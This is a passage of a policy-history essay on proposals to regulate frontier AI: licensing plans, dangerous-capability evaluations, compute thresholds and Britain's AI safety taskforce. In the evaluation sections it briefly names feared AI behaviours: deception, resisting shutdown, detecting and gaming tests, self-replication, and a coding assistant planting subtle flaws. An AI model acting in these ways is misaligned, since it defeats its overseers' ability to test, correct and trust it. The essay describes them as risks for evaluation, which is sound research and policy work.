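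He also thought the United States generally over-regulates, but he made an exception for AI because, by his account, half of the experts saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He was probably referring to a 2022 survey that the Future of Life Institute also cites, in which nearly half of more than 700 experts gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

Muehlhauser thought being able to slow AI down later, in the most dangerous period, was more important than slowing it down immediately, and he did not ask for a pause. The off switches in his last idea would make a later slowdown possible. He and the institute both feared catastrophe and supported several of the same policies, but they disagreed about what to do in 2023.

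The economist Tyler Cowen could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, as they do when they approve a new iPhone. But he thought the chip features would amount to "a complete surveillance society" for computers and drive a lot of activity underground. He also asked why Muehlhauser had left government subsidies for AI alone. Muehlhauser had partly answered this in a note in the post, where he said he had come to think, though not strongly, that such subsidies do net harm because they are likely to bring advanced AI closer.

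### The licensing plan from RAND

On 19 April, within days of Muehlhauser's post, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed his licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. Alstott asked them to keep it off the public internet. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a RAND spokesman explained that the plan was not yet final.

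An unsigned, undated document called *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* is probably that plan or a version of it. It does not name Alstott, but it cites research from April 2023 and contains the phrase "constrain the proliferation", which Politico quoted from Alstott's plan.

Its author proposed three layers of licences:

- *Hardware.* Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence. The holder would have to keep them secure and report large training runs.
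- *Creation.* A developer would need a licence for each very large training run. It would have to use methods that reduce the chance of a model that gives out nuclear secrets, designs biological or cyber weapons, or escapes like a computer worm.
- *Proliferation.* Independent evaluators would test the finished model before release. The requirements would be lighter for a chatbot that the company runs on its own computers, because it can still fix problems, and heavier for a model that anyone can download and modify.

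Each layer is meant to cover weaknesses in the others. Uploading a model anonymously is easy, so officials would struggle to enforce a release licence without knowing who was training what. Developers could hide their training unless officials also tracked the chips. A determined developer might still avoid both checks by training a model in small segments, so the proposal also includes a test at the end.

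The plan also explains, in more detail than Muehlhauser's post, how the government could do this. Congress could pass a new law with criminal penalties. Agencies could make compliance a condition of federal contracts, which would reach many AI developers through the cloud companies that sell to both them and the government. Or the president could use existing powers, including a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the government demand information from industry. The plan describes this last option as a "novel, though credible" use of the law. Six months later, the Biden administration based its own AI reporting rule on the same act. This is a closer match between the plan and government policy than a shared interest in testing would be.

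Parts of the plan are worded much like Muehlhauser's post. Both would require a licence to "bring together" masses of chips, and both raise the concern that developers will use undeclared hardware. One may have drawn on the other, or both on an earlier draft, since Muehlhauser wrote that experts were already working out the details of most of his ideas. A congressional staffer who read both in April 2023 was therefore probably not getting two independent opinions.

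RAND's president, Jason Matheny, wrote in an August 2023 Washington Post op-ed that oversight at the same three stages (hardware, training and deployment) could substantially reduce the danger, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), by RAND analyst Gregory Smith, gives an example in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it.

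### How tests would govern training and release

All these licences depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May by Toby Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023), set out the most detailed plan for doing so. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper counts a risk as extreme if it could, for example, kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or start a war between states.

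"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm. The paper lists nine abilities to test for: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, building other AI systems, detecting tests, and self-replication. Alignment evaluations measure whether a model would cause harm, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

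The two kinds of result combine in a simple rule. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities could cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Before release, such a model would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour. The assumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot excuse a dangerous ability by saying the model has behaved well so far.

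Before training a new model, developers would examine smaller or earlier models for warning signs and use them to forecast what the new one could do. They would then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If a result was bad enough, they should delay or pause training, find the cause, change the method, or train a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues add that in a mature system, a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator, which would amount to a licence.

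Before release, the developer would assess whether the model is safe to offer and what safeguards it needs. Rules could set a minimum period for this assessment so that outsiders have enough time to test the model. Release would then be gradual, with further tests whenever the developer changes the model or users discover something new. The proposal would also extend the tests to models that a company uses only internally, since a coding assistant could plant subtle flaws in the company's own software.

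Muehlhauser wanted reports of harms and close calls. Shevlane and colleagues propose an unusual kind of incident reporting, in which developers share worrying test results with one another or with regulators before anything has gone wrong. Regulators could then keep a list of banned training methods and add to it after a serious report.

Some of this testing had already begun. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether the models could spread copies of themselves. Google DeepMind was using a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

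The paper acknowledges that tests can miss a lot. People often discover a model's abilities long after its release. GPT-3, for example, had been in use for many months before researchers found that it did much better on some problems when it worked through them step by step. A model that recognizes a test could behave well only during the test. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. Alignment is harder to test than capability, because evaluators need to be confident about how a model will behave in situations they have never tried. In January 2024, Smith still judged that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy.

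These weaknesses affect licensing in particular. If evaluators miss a dangerous ability, a licence could give the public false confidence, and if they cannot agree on what counts as a pass, a regulator has no fair basis for refusing a licence. Shevlane and colleagues still advise policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable models and to state clearly in regulation that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks.

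### *Frontier AI Regulation* and its broad coalition

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and 22 colleagues, including Korinek, published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. Seven of the 24 had also worked on the May paper. Anderljung was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Eight of his co-authors listed an AI company among their affiliations (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm). Another was at CNAS, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and the authors thank Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky for comments.

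They start from three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate:

- *Unexpected capabilities.* Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and users find others after release.
- *Deployment safety.* Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model, partly because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. A model that writes a company's newsletter can also write propaganda.
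- *Proliferation.* Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, but running a copy is cheap. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it online.

Together, these problems are an argument against regulating AI only where it is used, such as in hospitals or banks. A dangerous model could be stolen before anyone deploys it, and criminals could use it outside any regulated industry.

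"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes three building blocks. Governments, companies and outside experts would develop safety standards. Disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection would let regulators see what developers are doing. The mechanism for ensuring compliance might be voluntary certification, a regulator with the power to fine, or licensing.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that developers, at a minimum, assess a model's dangerous abilities and how well they can control it, bring in outside experts, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and reassess the model when new information appears. It gives examples from biology. A chatbot that answers school-level questions needs no special restriction. An assistant that can help create vaccines, but can also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs strong safeguards. A model that can design a new pandemic pathogen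 and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* makes a more cautious case for licensing than the RAND plan. It says licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and could be excessive for the models of 2023. If models become dangerous enough, the paper suggests considering a licence requirement for release, as with new drugs, and perhaps for development too. As precedents for licensing development, it cites American laws that require special certification to test experimental aircraft and registration to work with certain pathogens. It suggests a compute threshold as one way to decide which models to cover.

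They also give reasons to wait: standards were immature, governments lacked expertise, and early rules might lock in the wrong requirements or protect large companies from competition. They recommend that governments start work on standards and visibility immediately and keep licensing as a later option. They ask for less incident reporting than Muehlhauser did, suggesting that companies could be required to report accidents above a certain severity.

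Some readers who feared extinction thought these proposals were too weak. They complained that the paper suggests licensing only half-heartedly, does not call for government oversight of training runs, and does not specify when a developer must stop. The paper proposes that regulators publicly name companies that break the rules, fine them, or shut out the worst offenders. The critics thought such penalties made no sense when a single violation could kill everyone. They also thought its authors were more worried about extinction than the paper suggests.

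Justin Bullock, a co-author, answered that the group had looked for steps that a diverse set of people could agree on, rather than ambitious new tools. He knew of no way to guarantee perfect compliance, and thought the models of the time did not require it. Anderljung conceded more, saying he thought something like licensing would be necessary for release, and ideally for training particularly risky models, backed by checks on who buys large amounts of computing power. He said that a paper with many co-authors usually ends up with weaker recommendations, but that a broad coalition in favour of regulating frontier models was worth that compromise.

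That is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to get the subject onto the agenda, and the paper gained credibility from having company staff and academics among its authors. But the published text does not fully show what its lead author wanted. A reader in government would have learned that 24 people thought licensing might become necessary, but not that one of the main authors already thought it was.

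### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an outline for an American AI law that put licensing first. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing data, and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit them, and a public database would record significant incidents.

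The outline contains three of the five tools (licensing, testing and incident reporting) but differs from the earlier proposals. It has no compute threshold, and it covers models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which Anderljung and colleagues leave to other rules. Muehlhauser wanted to keep many incident reports confidential, while the senators wanted consumers to be able to look them up. Much of the rest covers lawsuits over privacy and civil rights, faked sexual images, protection for children, and limits on exports to China and Russia.

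The evidence that funded groups produced the licensing clause is weak. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow is only a possible channel of influence, and the senators could have got the idea elsewhere. In May, the subcommittee they led heard from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had publicly urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. In its commentary on the framework, CSET notes that its executive director told a House committee in June that a new agency might be needed "to license AI software". CSET had good reason to claim credit if it could, but it says only that it hopes its work will continue to inform such proposals.

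Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). A year after the announcement, AGORA's tracker entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted.

Several things probably held back the proposal for a new licensing agency, which was never decisively voted down. Senate leaders chose another approach. Chuck Schumer's group published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024 but left most of the bill-writing to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. Schumer preferred separate bills to a single large package, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), and senators gave particular priority to AI in elections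 and to $32 billion a year in funding. A new licensing agency did not fit easily into that plan.

Licensing also had opponents. After Altman's hearing, Americans for Prosperity warned in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* that licensing would hold back innovation, burden competitors with costs, and help China catch up. AI companies were divided. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

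The proposals also left practical questions unanswered. Smith favoured licensing but could find no obvious government agency to run it. The Commerce Department had experience with export controls, the Energy Department had computing expertise and nuclear secrets, and a new agency would have to start from nothing. The senators' outline called for an independent body but did not explain how to staff it or what a model would have to do to pass. In 2025 the two senators proposed a narrower bill that would require the most advanced models to go through a federal evaluation program before release (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

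### Extinction, public safety and national security

These texts gave governments quite different reasons to act. The starkest was in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of late May 2023, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They declared that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. The Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

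Muehlhauser was just as open about his reasons, writing that he considered "full-blown existential risk" from AI a plausible and urgent concern. Anderljung and colleagues described much the same danger as a severe risk to public safety. Their examples included the ability to evade human control, along with new weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks, but they said little about where that ability might lead. They may have chosen this framing out of caution about how the public would react, or simply because public safety was the reason all 24 of them shared. In News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023), Blumenthal instead justified the framework by saying he had seen how impersonations and fraudulent photographs can mislead people.

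Alstott testified at a Senate hearing on threats to national security, where senators heard that AI could help create extreme dangers and that the government might lack the authority to respond. A later bill in the U.S. Congress cites that hearing by name, which is better evidence of influence than anything in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline.

The testimony had alarmed Mitt Romney, and he and three other senators later proposed federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment, the same three stages as in the RAND plan. But *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, lists only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It omits AI systems that escape human control, which were a large part of what Muehlhauser and the Center for AI Safety feared.

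## Training compute as the trigger for regulation

A licence to train a model has to be issued before anyone knows what the model can do, so the 2023 proposals needed a way to identify dangerous models before they existed. In an appendix to their July paper, Anderljung and colleagues ask for a definition that a developer can apply to a planned model, for example one based on the data, algorithms and computing power it will use. They add that nobody had a rigorous method for predicting from such a plan whether the model would be dangerous.

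They considered several options and found none fully satisfying. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but developers would still not know in advance whether the rules covered a training run, and the list might grow until it burdened harmless models. Another option was to exempt any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe. But a model trained with less compute may have a better algorithm or dataset, and regulators might need sensitive information to compare the two models. The simplest option was to cover every general model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

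Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the computing power behind notable models, had already worked on measuring training compute. Open Philanthropy has funded both. GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, addressed to the White House science office, called compute a "particularly promising" point for governing frontier models and proposed that developers report large training runs.

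### How to count the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. As each token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much work, or four more operations, because it must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate results in each layer. The total is six operations per parameter per token.

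OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the same formula.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the training compute threshold at 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU AI Act uses 10^25.

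| Model | Training compute | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |

GPT-3's training took more than 10^23 operations, but the American rule would not have covered it, because that threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data and GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text. The largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 operations, but less than half the general American threshold of 10^26.

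These figures are totals for a whole training run, but press reports often confuse them with speeds. For example, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* describes 10^26 as a number of calculations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26.

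### Where 10^26 came from

In April 2023, Muehlhauser suggested export controls on models above a compute threshold, giving the example of "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". Converting this into a number of operations requires a rental price for chips and a utilization rate, which is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves.

A developer renting A100s at $2 an hour and achieving 40 percent utilization would get about 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion. A billion dollars would buy 500 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10^12 chip-seconds, enough for about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. The price would have to exceed about $4.50 an hour before the same money bought less than 10^26.

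By later estimates, Muehlhauser's $1 billion would buy even more compute. Heim and Koessler assume newer H100 chips at $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that rate, $1 billion would buy about 14 times as many operations. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) puts the cost closer to $100 million in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, so $1 billion would buy about ten times as many. On any of these assumptions, Muehlhauser's example would have covered fewer models than the executive order did.

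The figure of 10^26 also appeared that spring in an unfinished list of policy ideas, whose author had read Muehlhauser's post. The list mentioned a cap on training compute that might start at 10^26 in 2023 and double every year, which would have banned larger training runs outright. In July, Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 as an example in two possible rules. A regulator might presume that any general model trained with more compute than that could be dangerous, or might exempt every model trained with less.

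The executive order followed in October 2023 and the EU AI Act in 2024. By 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described 10^26 operations as a standard for additional scrutiny.

These texts do not show how the figure passed from one to the next, or who chose it for the executive order. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) found no justification for 10^26 or 10^25 in the policies that used them. She wrote that it is "very hard to trace" how compute thresholds caught on so quickly, though she thought the American figure had probably influenced the European debate.

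The shared figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 as of July 2024, while outside estimates put GPT-4 and a few others above 10^25. Anyone who wanted a round number just beyond the largest models of 2023 would probably have chosen 10^26. Both AI companies and scholars had supported a compute threshold, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Funded researchers may have supplied the number, but officials could also have taken it from a company or worked it out for themselves.

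### A filter for deciding which models to examine

Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, make the most detailed case for compute thresholds, but they begin by conceding that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links between the two are loose. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which compute does not measure.

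Supporters of compute thresholds still think training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute in advance. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A developer can train a model to fail a capability test, but cutting compute to stay below the threshold will usually produce a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

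Heim and Koessler therefore propose two stages. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, not the compute, would then determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, such as better security, but the developer could drop them if the model proved harmless. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Rules on discrimination or copyright would not depend on compute, because small models can cause those harms too.

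*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with distinct functions that cannot replace one another. State senator Scott Wiener, whose 2024 California bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations, also presented it as a filter, telling critics that it was a clear way to exempt models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm.

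If compute is only a filter, some objections are much weaker. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to take 10^26 operations. A regulator could stop that work under a licensing rule, but a reporting rule would only require the developer to file a report. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with requirements that are easy to meet. By that principle, a compute threshold is a better basis for requiring reports than for requiring the licences Muehlhauser wanted.

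They also recommend revising the threshold regularly, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also put dangerous capabilities, or the threshold itself, within reach of more small developers, and a regulator may want to raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated companies manageable. A regulator might also raise it if experience shows that models above it are harmless.

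A fixed compute threshold will cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. In March 2024, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, because he thought a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $10 million and many companies had already spent that much.

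### Small models that perform like large ones

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in an essay that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to be useful.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of openly available models, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39 to 77 percent. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hooker credits cleaner data, better training methods, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

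The leaderboard sorts models by parameters, so this evidence against compute thresholds is weaker than it first appears. By the formula 6ND, which estimates training compute, a model with a tenth of the parameters uses as much compute if it is trained on ten times as much text. Distillation also needs a capable model to learn from, so a threshold may still cover the larger model, though not a developer who copies its abilities using little compute.

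Hooker's objection that compute doesn't reliably predict a model's abilities is harder to answer. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's error in predicting text will fall as compute increases, but regulators worry about specific abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved quite steadily with compute, while others have improved erratically. Hooker concludes that there is little scientific support for any particular threshold. For example, a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the executive order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations sixfold without appearing to be notably more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that rule by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biology.

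They reply that Hooker identifies some real problems but misdescribes the regulations and overlooks what thresholds are for. Their reply is partly fair. Hooker faults thresholds for treating models the same whether or not they have had safety training, but a threshold is a filter that is supposed to catch both kinds so that evaluators can tell them apart. But a filter fails if it misses dangerous models, and developments since 2024 have made that more likely.

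Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) to be gradual and unlikely to let a model match one trained with vastly more compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26, and that nearly all the other leading companies soon copied the approach.

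A threshold on training compute doesn't count inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make the whole approach fail, since a user with enough computing power could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. An older model such as GPT-4 may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference, but some newer systems kept improving as their compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

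Counting inference as well, the obvious remedy, would make the total depend on how each customer uses the model. The same model could then be above the threshold in one office and below it in another, and nobody could know the figure before training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

Training compute has also become harder to define. Companies now do more training after the first stage, known as pre-training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that this later training takes 10 to 20 percent of the total compute, up from about 1 percent. They ask whether the total should include failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, but the preamble to the EU AI Act also counts compute used for later training and for generating artificial data. Two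 jurisdictions with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

Supporters of thresholds have a reasonable answer to some of these objections. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in the largest models, a threshold lets regulators see them early, even if smaller models catch up later. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that the thresholds do not capture exactly what regulators want, but this is a poor reason to do nothing.

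### Alternatives to a fixed number

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves, much as the EU's poverty-risk line, set at 60 percent of median income, rises with wages. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures, which guarantees that some models get attention every year. But a developer could not know before training whether a model would rank that high, because its performance can be measured only once it is finished. The proposal therefore gives up the advantage that attracted regulators to compute, which is that it can be estimated before training.

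In 2025 and 2026, even sympathetic reviewers treated compute as a provisional measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, so any sharp boundary will be imperfect, and calls for a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) want the EU's AI Office to reconsider its thresholds because distillation and specialized small models are making them poor indicators of risk. Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for the project from Amazon, Microsoft and others, though the paper says the views are the authors' own.

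#### Capability triggers

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, such as skill at designing pathogens. This is closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, which is the problem that using compute was meant to solve. The law would also depend entirely on tests that can miss an ability or be gamed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. That would be especially harmful while the public depends on the same companies for most of what it knows about the risks. The objection is much weaker if another trigger, such as compute or spending, already requires the company to test. Heim and Koessler use capability thresholds in this way, as a second stage.

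#### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal is to regulate the company. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Muehlhauser had applied the same figure to a single training run. Both authors describe their proposal as exploratory. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

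They compare AI with banking, where regulators oversee the whole bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if it is badly run. Drugs stay much the same after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one. They think AI is more like banking because much of the danger lies outside any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine many small models into a powerful system.

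Regulating the company also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and recombine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and between those dates if it made an especially risky decision. The requirements could range from disclosure to rules as strict as those for nuclear power plants, so choosing a company-based trigger does not settle the argument over licensing.

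A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that this would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Their definition of covered research may cause more trouble, because it depends partly on whether a company aims to build models that reason about as well as a typical person. Companies could dispute that as readily as they dispute how to count operations.

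They also discuss mixed triggers. A law could cover all the risky activities of any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, or it could apply only if the company also spends more than a certain amount. Such triggers still rely on a number that outsiders can check, and they extend the rules beyond individual models, but the problems of measuring compute remain.

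The more serious objection is that a spending threshold misses cheap but dangerous models. A frugal company could build one for much less than $1 billion a year, and as methods improve, models from developers well behind the leaders might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. A compute threshold has the same weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary then, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan more confidently support heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure from attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

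## Britain's taskforce and AI Security Institute, 2021 to 2026

To oversee frontier models, Britain has relied mainly on a safety institute that tests them with the companies' consent. It has never adopted a compute threshold or a licence for these models. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa describes the institute as the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced models. By the time it opened in 2023, groups concerned about the long-term future had been lobbying British officials for several years.

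### Long-term risk before ChatGPT

One of those groups was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank set up by former civil servants and funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its June 2021 report *Future Proof*, which Toby Ord co-wrote, covered AI, pandemics and other extreme risks. On AI, it recommended that the government track progress in the field, bring in more technical experts, and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

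In September 2021, the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine that matches people at most mental tasks but pursues goals its makers did not intend. Few people outside AI safety research used the term "non-aligned" at the time, so the wording is some evidence that someone from that field influenced the text. It does not show whether that person worked at a think tank, a university or a company.

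The sentence had little visible effect. In its white paper of 29 March 2023, the government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. It mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger.

### Spring and summer 2023

Within six months, Rishi Sunak's government had changed course:

- *24 April.* The government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, intended at first largely to build up Britain's own AI capability.
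- *24 May.* Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The official statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats".
- *Early June.* Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, about a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as being in "a state of panic".
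- *18 June.* The government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce. In April he had written in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy the human race.
- *7 September.* Hogarth renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The government had promised the funding five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot explain it. The statement may help explain why the taskforce put much more emphasis on safety once Hogarth arrived. Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety company, so his interest in safety did not depend on a grant.

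### Advisers, partners and staff

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed its first advisers and partners in a progress report that September. Several had ties to longtermist funders:

| Person or organization | Part in the British effort | Earlier ties |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy; co-founder of the Alignment Research Center |
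| ARC Evals | Partner in assessing risks before the summit | Part of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported |
| Redwood Research | Worked with the taskforce; a former researcher joined it | Open Philanthropy grantee |
| RAND (Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton) | Worked with the taskforce | Open Philanthropy grantee |
| Center for AI Safety | Partner; a former researcher joined the taskforce | Open Philanthropy grantee |
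| David Krueger | Helped plan the research | About $1 million from Open Philanthropy for his research |
| Jade Leung | Joined in October 2023; chief technology officer from 2024 | Led research at GovAI, then worked at OpenAI |

The taskforce's other board members, partners and hires came from more varied backgrounds. Three of the seven initial board members were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A fourth was a family doctor. The partners also included Trail of Bits, a commercial cybersecurity firm, and the taskforce hired people from DeepMind and Microsoft.

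Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* raised possible conflicts of interest. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and the government did not answer when asked whether he still had a financial interest in it. Matt Clifford, the board's vice chair and one of Sunak's representatives for the summit, had co-founded an investment company that took money from two founders of DeepMind. The taskforce said its department's usual conflict-of-interest rules would apply to every appointment.

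The list is good evidence that people supported by longtermist donors did much of the early work, but weak evidence that they persuaded Sunak to begin it, because most of them joined after he had announced the taskforce and the summit. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Very few people anywhere had tested a model for dangerous capabilities, among them staff at ARC Evals, who had done so for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that wanted such tests for any reason would have had to recruit from the same small field, and the donors' clearest contribution was funding much of that field before ministers needed it.

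The department's only researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a doctorate under Krueger to join in April. Hogarth credits Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of the British investments in frontier AI safety but does not say which ones.

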